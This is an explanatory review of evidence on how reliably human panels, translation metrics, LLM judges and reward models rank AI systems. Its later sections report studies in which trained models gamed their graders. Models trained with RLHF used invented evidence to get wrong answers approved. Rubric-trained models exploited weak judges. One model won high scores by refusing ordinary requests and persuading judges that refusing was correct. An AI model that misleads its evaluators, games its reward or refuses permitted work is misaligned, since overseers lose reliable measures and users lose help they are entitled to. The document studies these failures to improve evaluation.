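observed error = c₀ × noise + bias + c₁ × variance

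Noise is how often the human verdict used as the answer key is wrong because the panel was finite. Bias is 1 if the metric would rank the wrong system higher even with unlimited text, and 0 otherwise. Variance is how often the metric's verdict on a finite test set differs from its verdict with unlimited text.

The multipliers account for errors that can cancel. If the metric's usual answer is wrong, a random departure from it gives the right answer, so c₁ is −1 instead of 1. If the metric performs at chance, a mistake in the answer key is as likely to raise its score as to lower it, so c₀ is zero.

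The table shows the averages as percentages of pairs. The noise and variance columns already include the multipliers. ROUGE scores a summary by counting the word sequences it shares with reference summaries.

| Task and rater | Observed error | Noise | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, human panel | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0 | 4.7 |
| Translation, BERTScore | 10.2 | 0.3 | 8.6 | 1.3 |
| Translation, chrF | 12.4 | 1.0 | 10.5 | 0.9 |
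| Translation, BLEU | 14.1 | 0.8 | 12.7 | 0.7 |
| Summaries, human experts | 6.7 | 2.2 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Summaries, ROUGE | 29.6 | −0.6 | 29.4 | 0.8 |

Almost all of the metrics' error is bias, so giving them more text to score would hardly help. The human panels in this table beat every metric, but they were large, with between about 1,300 and 5,600 judgments per system. Smaller panels make more mistakes, and a panel with about 600 judgments per system was as likely as BERTScore to pick the wrong system. That figure is an average over all the pairs, including those with wide gaps, so it doesn't establish that BERTScore is as accurate as 600 judgments per system on a close pair.

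The resampling method may also be unfair to the metrics. It treats the average of all the ratings as the truth, but that average can rank two nearly equal systems in the wrong order. Some of the 8.6% counted against BERTScore may therefore be cases where the metric was right. Wei and Jia mention a precedent from WMT's 2020 evaluation, in which human raters disagreed with most metrics about two systems and a second round of human ratings agreed with the metrics.

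For summarisation, Wei and Jia compared 17 systems using three expert ratings of each summary. ROUGE's variance was about as low as BLEU's, but it picked the wrong system in 29% of pairs even after allowing for noise and limited text. No metric came close to the experts, even when the comparison used very few expert judgments. If someone repeated the test, ROUGE would give nearly the same wrong answers, and that consistency would make them look reliable.

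### Ten thousand judgments for one point

Hiring better raters can remove only part of the variance in human ratings. Ratings vary because raters are inconsistent, but also because each system translates some sentences better than others. Wei and Jia separated the two sources using sentences that several people had rated. In the 2019 data, raters accounted for 459 of the total variance of 830 (28.8²), and sentences for the other 371. A perfect annotator, who always gave a sentence its true score, would remove only the raters' share, so one perfect judgment would be as informative as about 2.2 ordinary ones (830/371).

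They then found that reliably detecting a one-point gap would take at least 10,000 perfect judgments. The usual sample-size formula gives a similar figure. Its multiplier is 26 for a 95% chance of detection, instead of 15.7 for 80%, so with a variance of 371, a one-point difference takes about 9,650 perfect judgments per system, or about 21,600 judgments from ordinary raters. A three-point gap takes only a ninth as many, but the top five Chinese–English systems in 2019 were all within three points of one another.

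These figures are somewhat pessimistic because they assume that the two systems' ratings are unrelated. If people rate both systems on the same sentences, some of the variation cancels. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) compared the two designs on six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024. With unrelated samples, the variance of the human comparison was on average 16% to 181% higher, depending on the dataset. Using the same sentences would therefore cut the number of ratings needed by between a seventh and two-thirds, but detecting a one-point gap would still take thousands.

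Metrics reach statistical significance easily. In more than half of the system pairs where human ratings showed no significant difference, BERTScore showed one. Wei and Jia suggest that metrics may be the only evidence developers have when comparing very similar systems. They may be right, but a badly biased metric can reach significance just as easily.

Gao and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals from the scores of GEMBA, an LLM judge for translation, and found that only about 30% of the intervals contained the difference in the full set of human ratings. Combining GEMBA's scores with a small human-rated sample brought coverage close to 95%. In another test, scores from MetricX, a learned metric, for 880 sentences detected some differences less often than 80 human ratings did.

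### Crowd workers against professional translators

Wei and Jia acknowledge that all their results assume unbiased human ratings. WMT's raters in those years were crowd workers and researchers. Earlier studies had found that system rankings changed when people judged grammar instead of meaning, or when professional linguists did the rating. If crowd workers consistently prefer the wrong thing, collecting more of their ratings won't help, because the "perfect annotator" in the power analysis is free of their inconsistency but would still share their bias.

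*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) tested crowd ratings against professional ones. Professional translators reviewed output from WMT's 2020 evaluation, covering ten sources for each of two language directions, English–German and Chinese–English. Some of the sources were human translators. The professionals marked each error and its severity under a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), rather than giving an overall impression. The penalty was 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error and 25 for a completely garbled sentence. Three professionals scored every sentence.

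The professionals ranked the human translations first in both directions. WMT's own raters had ranked one of the Chinese–English human translations last. They had also ranked a German translation last, apparently because linguists had deliberately paraphrased it as freely as possible. The professionals ranked that translation third, above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues concluded that crowd workers prefer literal translations that are easy to rate.

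They then compared the automatic metrics with the professionals' ranking of the machine systems. Nearly all the metrics matched this ranking more closely than WMT's human ratings did. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau, where 1 means an identical order) was 0.64 for English–German and 0.44 for Chinese–English. On Chinese–English, WMT's human ratings were negatively correlated with the professionals' ranking.

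This is good evidence that an automated grader can track real differences that a human panel misses, because the professionals worked independently of the metrics. But the test was small, with only seven machine systems for English–German and eight for Chinese–English. With so few, the typical metric's rank correlation was not statistically significant for either language pair. The result also suggests a different explanation from Wei and Jia's, which is that crowd panels do worse than metrics because their ratings are noisy, a problem more ratings would fix. Here, the crowd seems to have had the wrong preferences.

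The same metrics also failed to detect the much larger difference between machine and human translations. When Freitag and colleagues added the human translations to the list, the average correlation fell to 0.12 for English–German and 0.16 for Chinese–English. The professionals easily told the two apart, giving the best English–German system 2.02 error points per sentence and the human translations between 0.75 and 1.41. So the metrics could put similar machine systems in roughly the right order, but they did not reliably rank the better human translations above them. A metric's sensitivity to one kind of change is therefore not good evidence of its sensitivity to another.

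Professional ratings also require large samples to rank systems reliably. Freitag and colleagues estimated that roughly reproducing the ranking from their full dataset would take 951 ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English, where the systems were closer in quality.

### Human raters ranked alongside metrics

*Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, 2025) tests whether metrics that can beat crowd workers can also match professionals. It uses WMT test sets that several separate groups of people had rated. It takes one group's MQM ratings as the reference and ranks the other groups alongside the metrics by how well each agrees with those ratings.

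For comparisons between systems, they used soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, this measure takes two p-values from one-sided tests of whether the first system is better than the second, one based on the reference ratings and one on the rater or metric under test. The pair's score is 1 minus the gap between the two p-values, and the final score is the average over all pairs. The table gives the results as percentages.

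| Test set | Best metric | Other human groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 English–German | 86.8 | 85.9 to 96.5 |
| 2022 English–German | 94.9 | 66.6 to 94.5 |
| 2023 English–German | 94.5 | 88.9 to 93.5 |
| 2023 Chinese–English | 93.2 | 86.3 to 95.5 |
| 2024 English–Spanish | 86.1 | 80.1 (one group) |

In 2020, most human groups ranked above every metric. In 2023 and 2024, most human groups ranked below several metrics, and metrics did even better at ranking different translations of the same sentence. Many of the gaps in the table are not statistically significant.

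Soft pairwise accuracy can't show whether a metric is more sensitive than the reference raters. Suppose the raters can't separate two systems and their p-value is 0.5. A metric that also finds no difference, with a p-value of 0.5, scores 1.0 on that pair. A metric that correctly detects a small difference, with a p-value of 0.01, scores 0.51, and so does a metric that reaches the same p-value through bias. This is reasonable for a measure of agreement, but it penalises a metric for detecting differences the raters couldn't.

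Even when a metric outranks human raters in a fair comparison, the result needs careful interpretation. Suppose two groups of raters, one of them used as the reference, give scores that correlate at 0.5, and each group's scores are the truth plus independent errors of the same size. Each group then correlates with the truth at √0.5, or 0.71. If the metric's errors are unrelated to the reference group's, it can outrank the second group only by correlating with the truth at more than 0.71, which makes it more accurate than that group.

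But developers often train metrics on ratings from the same scheme, and sometimes from the same people, so a metric can share the reference group's errors. If it correlates with the truth at 0.6 and with the reference group's errors at 0.3, its correlation with the reference ratings is 0.71 × (0.6 + 0.3), or 0.64. It then outranks the second human group, at 0.5, despite being less accurate. Proietti and colleagues raise this problem and cite researchers who got very high agreement by tuning a metric to match the individual raters.

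They give other reasons not to declare human parity:

- The measure for ranking translations of a single sentence seems to favour metrics, which give decimal scores, over people, who give a limited number of values.
- The 2023 English–German comparison covered only 145 segments, and most of the human groups were in the same statistical tier as simple metrics such as BLEU. The ratings may have been poor.
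- A metric that assesses only how fluent a translation is did as well as one human group at comparing systems. The test texts may have been so easy that little besides fluency separated the systems.

In *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's translation team compared TransRubric, a grader that averages the scores of two LLM judges, with ten professional annotators. TransRubric and the annotators all scored three translations of each of 217 texts. The standard deviation of the scores for one translation averaged 15.6 points across the ten people but only 3.3 points across ten runs of TransRubric. Tencent describes TransRubric as far more consistent than people, but ten people are bound to differ more than ten runs of one program. A fair comparison would have needed one person to score everything ten times, or ten different automated graders.

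TransRubric also chose the better of two translations 59.9% of the time, compared with an average of 54.7% for the ten annotators, though three of them did slightly better than TransRubric. Experts had produced the answer key by revising the annotators' own scores, which, if anything, should have favoured the annotators.

### How large a difference people agree with

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, approached the problem from the other direction. They asked how far apart two systems' metric scores have to be before people notice a difference. They used human ratings from a private collection of 6,530 pairs of systems, covering 94 languages. For a given metric, the method had three steps:

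1. Sort the pairs by the difference between their metric scores.
2. At each size of difference, take the 300 closest pairs and count how often the metric and the human average favoured the same system.
3. Fit a smooth curve through the results, so that any difference x has an estimated rate of agreement f(x).

The curve was f(x) = φ₁ / (1 + exp(−φ₂x)), where φ₁ is the metric's maximum agreement and φ₂ sets how quickly the curve approaches it. The published thresholds imply that φ₁ is about 0.99 for CometKiwi and 0.89 for BLEU. For a CometKiwi difference of 0.85, with φ₂ at about 2.7, the curve gives 0.99 / (1 + exp(−2.3)), or 90%.

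| Agreement with people | BLEU | chrF | COMET-22 | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 1.39 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 2.34 | 1.63 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 90% | never | 3.05 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

A one-point gain on CometKiwi is strong evidence that people will prefer the system, but the same gain on BLEU is weak evidence. Some large BLEU differences still favour the system that people like less, so BLEU never reaches 90% agreement with human raters.

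The thresholds show how often a metric and the average human rating agree on which system is better, which isn't exactly the same as what people notice. When the difference in metric scores is near zero, the two can disagree because either the metric or the human panel is wrong. If one is right about 90% of close pairs and the other about 70%, and their errors are independent, they agree 66% of the time, whichever is more accurate. Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge that human ratings are unreliable for systems that are close in quality. A low rate of agreement therefore doesn't mean that a small difference in metric scores is false.

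The thresholds also don't transfer perfectly to other data. On 1,414 pairs from WMT's 2022 and 2023 evaluations, COMET-22 agreed with people more often than the thresholds predicted, and an older version of COMET that uses no references agreed much less often than predicted. Almost none of the translations in the private collection came from language models, so Kocmi and colleagues warned that metrics might behave differently on language models' translations.

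### Successive versions and unrelated systems

When comparing model versions, how far a score difference can be trusted depends on how the two systems are related. When Kocmi and colleagues compared a system with an improved version of itself, a two-point gain in BLEU matched the human verdict about 90% of the time. When they compared systems from different teams, the same gain matched it only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. CometKiwi remained much more reliable than BLEU for unrelated systems.

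BLEU's reliance on word matching explains much of this. Suppose the reference translation is "The talks broke down" and a system writes "The talks collapsed". BLEU lowers the score because the words don't match, even though the translation is fine. The next version of that system will probably write "collapsed" too, so the penalty cancels when the two versions are compared, and the remaining difference comes from whatever the developers changed. A rival system that happens to write "broke down" scores higher without being any better. The bias term in the score difference is therefore close to zero for two versions of the same system but can be large for unrelated systems.

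Part of the 90% agreement may arise because new versions are usually better, since developers usually release them when they think they've made an improvement. If people preferred the new version in 80% of these pairs, a metric that always scored the newer system higher would match their preference 80% of the time without measuring translation quality.

Two releases of the same language model are closer to the favourable case, as long as the update hasn't changed how the model writes. If the new version gives longer answers or formats them differently, grading it may be more like grading a rival system. The advantage also disappears if developers have used the metric to build the new version. Some translation systems produce several candidates and use a metric to choose between them, which raises their scores on that metric and similar ones. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in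 *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their ranking, based entirely on metrics, might favour such systems, and that the later human ranking would replace it.

### More sentences, smaller p-values

Developers often use statistical significance to decide whether to trust a metric difference. Kocmi and colleagues tested how significance depends on test set size by repeatedly drawing test sets of different sizes for the same pairs of systems and scoring the translations with CometKiwi. As the test sets grew, the average difference between the systems stayed about the same, but the p-value fell steadily.

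Statistical theory predicts this. Suppose the true CometKiwi difference between two systems is 0.1 and the per-sentence differences have a standard deviation of 3. With 500 sentences, the standard error is 3/√500, or 0.13, and the p-value is typically about 0.46. With 5,000 sentences, the standard error is 0.04 and the p-value is about 0.02, so the result is significant even though the true difference is still 0.1. On the fitted curve, people agree with CometKiwi's ranking of two systems that differ by 0.1 only about 56% of the time.

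Kocmi and colleagues still recommend significance tests, especially for small differences, because a test can rule out luck in the choice of sentences. They also suggest reporting the estimated agreement with human raters.

### Translation evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Much of this evidence is now dated, because BERTScore and BLEU are no longer the strongest metrics and WMT has replaced its crowd ratings. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that professional annotators rated the 2025 systems on more complex texts. They used MQM for two language pairs and, for most languages, Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which raters mark the faulty parts of a translation and give it a score.

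Professional ratings may not be a stable standard either. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) had professional linguists re-rate English–Russian translations from WMT's 2024 evaluation without time pressure. The new ratings differed substantially from the standard MQM and ESA ratings, and suggested that the best systems may have overtaken human translators in accuracy while still lagging in fluency. Evaluations focused on accuracy can miss this distinction. In 2021, professional raters had found machine translations well behind human ones in accuracy. The systems had improved a lot by the time of the new study, but the rating method had also changed.

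For 2026, WMT (2026) announced that it would no longer publish preliminary rankings from metrics or use metrics to choose which systems people rate. It also planned to switch to contrastive evaluation, in which raters score multiple translations at once (*Contrastive ESA*, 2026). This should help detect differences that are missed when raters score each translation separately.

WMT has also changed how it tests metrics. One of its measures now takes translations of the same source and checks whether the differences between their metric scores correlate with the differences between their human scores. This is closer to what a developer needs than correlation on single translations, but like any correlation, it can't show whether a metric exaggerates the differences.

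LLM judges now lead on these tests. Lavie (2025) reports in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that they did well at comparing whole systems in 2025, but that older metrics with access to a reference translation beat them on individual segments. By 2026 the judges were ahead on both, according to WMT results that *Hy-MT3* reproduces for eight language directions. A judge using Gemini 3.6 Flash reached a correlation of 0.74 on score differences and a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.92 on whole systems, compared with 0.61 and 0.86 for COMET-22.

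CometKiwi, which Kocmi and colleagues had recommended as the main metric two years earlier, came last of the 11 graders listed, with 0.43 and 0.72. Even chrF did better, with 0.60 and 0.89. The texts, the translation systems and the human rating method had all changed since 2024, so it's hard to say which was responsible. The reference translations had changed too, and consisted of machine translations that people had edited or that a program had selected and reviewed (WMT, 2026). That could have affected chrF but not CometKiwi, which doesn't use reference translations. A developer who still treated a CometKiwi gain of 0.85 as 90% certain to match human judgment would be relying on a threshold that nobody has shown to hold for current systems.

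## Errors people miss when an answer key exists

When a task has an answer key, such as the tests a computer program must pass, researchers can establish which version of a model is better without relying on human raters or an automated grader. If version B solves more problems than version A but a panel rates them equally, the panel has missed an improvement. An automated grader is wrong if it scores B higher than A when B solves no more problems. Researchers can't check most translations this way, because readers' judgement is the only standard.

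Researchers get answer keys in several ways. Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the correct one. For questions about a long text, people who have read all of it with no time limit can agree on the right answer. Researchers can also insert a bug into a program, so they know about the error even if nobody else finds it. Answer keys can contain mistakes, and a program may pass every test but fail on an untested input. But the people who make the keys usually have far more time than a rater, and they don't need to know which model version will score better. The main drawback is that answer keys cover correctness but not qualities such as empathy.

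### Bugs that paid reviewers overlook

OpenAI uses a language model to review all of its own code changes, and by October 2025 the model was also reviewing more than 100,000 outside changes a day. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that when the model comments on a change, the programmer alters the code 52.7% of the time. This suggests that the model finds problems programmers have overlooked, although a programmer might accept a trivial comment or ignore a good one. The paper also describes a test on bugs that people had already found, but notes that this test can't establish whether anything else the model reports is correct.

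Inserted bugs avoid this limit, and OpenAI had used them a year earlier to test CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques of code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe the procedure:

1. A contractor edits a program written by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug, and writes a description of it.
2. The contractor checks that an existing LLM critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts (a rule that OpenAI didn't strictly enforce).
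3. Other contractors and the LLM critics review the program.
4. Contractors compare four critiques without knowing who wrote them, and use the description to rate whether each one caught the bug.

The last step still depends on human judgement, but checking a critique against a known bug is much easier than finding the bug. Raters also agreed with one another more when they had a description of the bug.

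The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, took about 50 minutes per program, and could run the code and look things up. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. Step 2 probably made the test harder for the models, since it favoured bugs that a model had missed. CriticGPT had an advantage because most of its training data contained inserted bugs, but ChatGPT beat the reviewers without that training.

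McAleese and colleagues thought the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know some of the software libraries. Most of the bugs were therefore perceptible to people, who could recognise them once someone had pointed them out. Written critiques have an advantage over bare scores here, because a programmer can check a claim that a particular line fails on a particular input. Looking at a few answers isn't enough to check a grader's claim that version B is 0.1 points better.

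CriticGPT also reported nonexistent and trivial bugs much more often than people did. Critic models that reported more nonexistent bugs also caught more real ones, since a longer list is more likely to include both. When contractors edited CriticGPT's drafts, the resulting critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer false claims. For the reviewer that OpenAI now uses, Trębacz and colleagues chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers ignore a tool that wastes their time.

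False alarms can distort a comparison between versions even when the grader catches most bugs. Suppose a grader flags 80% of programs that contain a bug and 20% of those that don't. If 30% of version A's programs contain bugs, the grader flags 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38%. If 20% of version B's do, it flags 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. A real improvement of 10 points appears as 6. If version B also writes in an unfamiliar style that raises the false alarm rate to 28%, the grader flags 38% of its programs and the measured improvement disappears. Inserting bugs into programs makes it possible to measure how often a grader catches errors, but measuring false alarms requires clean code, and it's hard to be certain that a program has no bugs.

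McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that one annotator had rated flawless. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a person checked it, and in 24% of cases they agreed that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 24% seems to cover only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and a confident critique may sway its reader. These tasks have no answer key, so it's unclear how much of the gap consists of real errors.

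### Approval that rises without correctness

Researchers now dispute the best-known experiment on whether training can fool human raters. The experiment used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model to predict human ratings and then train the language model to score well on it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models this way and had people judge answers from before and after training.

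In one task, the model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). It chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. The other task was programming. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run the program and write their own tests. The answer key was a set of unit tests, with an average of 34 per problem.

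For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. They trained one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers, and the other on ratings of arguments about similar passages. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest unit tests, because reviewers in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

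| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. After training with the task-specific reward, raters did worse than if they had tossed a coin. With the general reward, about half the answers were wrong, so approving 23.5 points more of the wrong ones would raise overall approval by nearly 12 points, more than the 9.4 observed. All of the apparent improvement could therefore have come from wrong answers. (This is only approximate, because Wen and colleagues calculated the last column from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

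The raters tried at least as hard on the trained models' answers as on answers from before the training. Readers used their full three minutes on both, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained models' programs. But the trained models argued more consistently and used invented evidence more convincingly. Their faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed all three to five tests that a rater had written.

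Automated detectors did no better, and only the answer key showed that the model hadn't improved. The reward score rose during training, as intended. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, but it did little better than chance. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it.

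Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original study's training code. It cut the reading passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from them. The reward models never saw the passages, so they could only reward an argument for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward, complete passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, though they found that the original code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

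*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They argued that smaller companies often have to shorten texts, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates a rater with no time to read it. That may be true of some real projects, but their paper had presented its setup as standard practice and never mentioned shortening the texts or withholding the passage.

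The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, but not the finding that raters approved more wrong answers after training. Raters can therefore report progress when an answer key shows none, which is a reason not to judge a grader by human approval alone.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar split without an answer key. RLHF increased the share of answers with a top satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%, while all four kinds of misleading language the study counted became more common.

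### When a model trains against its grader

In 2026, several groups showed that a grader can judge a model's ordinary answers accurately and then fail once the model is trained to get high scores from it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to grade a small model's answers to medical and science questions against lists of criteria. They compared its decisions with those of a panel of three stronger models from different companies. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of the medical criteria and wrongly passed 10.3%.

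At each training checkpoint, GPT-4o-mini passed some criteria that it had previously failed. In medicine, all three panel members rejected 39% of these new passes at first and 65% by the end. The scores GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising, while the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate test of health answers, the model improved until step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A developer using GPT-4o-mini to choose between those two checkpoints would have picked the later, worse one.

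A stronger grader, gpt-oss-120b, largely prevented this. It agreed with the panel on 92.1% of medical criteria before training, and the share of new passes that were wrong stayed between 15% and 21%. HealthBench scores rose until the end of training. But when Mahmoud and colleagues had strong judges compare the answers overall, without the criteria, the judges preferred the untrained model's. The criteria rewarded more information, and the trained model's answers had become less accurate and less concise.

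The panel agreed with human graders about as well as people agree with one another on similar tasks, but none of these judges is an answer key. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same problem in medical consultations. Training raised a model's score for covering the required content by five points but lowered its score for appropriateness by 28. A judge related to the training grader passed answers that another company's judge failed on about a quarter of physicians' criteria before training and on nearly half afterwards.

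Developers usually check a grader on answers from an untrained model. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that earns two undeserved points. The phrase adds 0.002 points to the average and hardly affects the grader's correlation with human ratings. Training then rewards answers that contain the phrase, so the model learns to use it every time, and the average bias rises to two points even though the grader hasn't changed. In the version-difference formula, b_A is 0.002 and b_B is 2.

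*Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a constant bias can't explain why a training grader's score rises while a better judge's score falls. But the better judge's score could fall without any loss of quality if that judge penalises length and training makes answers longer.

### How far a score can rise before quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this process in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model as the truth. The gold model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they used most of these pairs to train smaller proxy models to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

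They optimised it with reinforcement learning and, separately, with best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. They measured how far the results had moved from the original model using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of different outputs. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for its square root, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

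best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers, and the gain is 1.0. With 60,000 answers, d is 3.16 and the gain has fallen to 0.66, while the proxy's score has kept rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted the best-of-n formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

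Random errors alone wouldn't cause the decline. If quality and the proxy's errors are independent and normally distributed, the share of any score increase that is real is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If quality has four times the variance of the errors, 80% of any increase in the score is a real increase in quality. Quality can fall only if the relationship between score and quality stops holding on unfamiliar answers. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the proxy's training data, so it learns to reward length, and the model then writes answers far longer than any in that data.

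Bigger proxies and more training data reduced the problem, but data helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They proved that, in a simplified mathematical model, the possible gain grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of the KL divergence and log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. The best gold scores in their experiments followed this pattern closely, although for the smallest proxy a formula using log M instead of its square root fitted almost equally well.

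*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that a gold model can also be wrong. The study used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored immediately reached an agreement of 0.88 with the gold judge (Krippendorff's alpha), and a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before scoring reached 0.86. Models trained against the 14-billion-parameter judge received nearly perfect scores from it while their gold scores fell. Models trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge received high scores from both it and the gold judge, so the agreement figures did not predict which judge would work better in training.

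Training can also raise a model's scores to the grader's maximum. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that after one training run, all eight of the model's answers got full marks for 41.2% of prompts.

Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from one of the models that had satisfied both judges. In every one, the model refused an ordinary request and persuaded the judges that refusing was correct. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target this trick, but the judge still missed it. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the same model scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, ahead of Gemini 2.5, even though its answers were plainly not good creative writing.

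## Clinicians' rubrics applied to health chatbots

Most health advice cannot be checked against an answer key, and it takes clinical judgement to say whether a chatbot responded well to someone who hinted at suicide. Developers therefore ask clinicians to write a rubric, a scoring guide that describes good and harmful answers. An LLM judge then applies the rubric to more conversations than clinicians could read.

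### How VERA-MH scores a chatbot

VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Spring Health, a mental health company, released the first version in 2025. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe the current one, which has four steps:

1. A language model plays a user, following one of 100 personas. Thirty personas have a high suicide risk, 30 medium, 30 low and 10 none. Some talk openly about their thoughts, while others only hint at them.
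2. The simulated user talks with the chatbot for up to 30 turns. The recommended test has two conversations per persona.
3. An LLM judge reads each conversation and answers up to 35 questions, one at a time. Most ask whether the chatbot did something harmful or left out something important.
4. A program reports how often the chatbot received each rating on each of five dimensions.

The rubric's dimensions are whether the chatbot detects possible risk, asks about it directly, guides the user to human help, is supportive, and respects the limits of what an AI should do. The possible ratings are "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" and "not relevant".

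Within each dimension, the judge starts with the most serious failures and stops at the first one it finds. Developers can see why a chatbot lost marks, but the scale is coarse. If an old version fails to give a crisis number and also discourages the user from seeing a therapist, while the new version only fails to give the number, both get "high potential for harm", although the new version is safer. A trivial edit can also have a large effect. A chatbot that never reminds users it is an AI can't get "best practice" for respecting limits, so adding a one-sentence reminder to every conversation could change its rating in most of them.

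### Two rounds of validation

In *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025), 15 licensed clinicians rated 75 early conversations, with at least three clinicians rating each. An automated judge rated the chatbots' behaviour as best practice 88% of the time, compared with 46% for the clinicians. The clinicians chose the worst rating, "actively damaging", 7% of the time, and the judge never used it. A developer relying on that judge would have seen no change if a new version had doubled the damaging behaviour.

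The clinicians were a poor standard of comparison, however, because two clinicians rating the same conversation gave different ratings 57% of the time. Belli and colleagues blamed limited training and unclear wording in the rubric. They then rewrote the rubric as a series of narrow questions, reduced the number of possible ratings from five to four, and trained the next group of clinicians more thoroughly.

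*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports the second round. That round used 90 conversations, 30 each with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, in which simulated users followed ten personas. Six Spring Health clinicians rated the conversations, three to each, without knowing which chatbot was involved. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for each comparison.

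| Comparison | Alpha | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with one another | 0.77 | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the clinicians' majority rating | 0.82 | 0.75 to 0.87 |
| GPT-4o with the majority rating | 0.81 | 0.75 to 0.87 |
| GPT-5.2 with the majority rating | 0.78 | 0.71 to 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with the majority rating | 0.77 | 0.70 to 0.84 |
| GPT-4o and individual clinicians together | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.81 |

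The 0.81 doesn't show that GPT-4o is a better rater than a clinician, because a majority rating is less noisy than one person's. The last row is a fairer comparison. Adding GPT-4o to the group of clinicians hardly changed the group's agreement, so it was about as consistent with them as another clinician would be.

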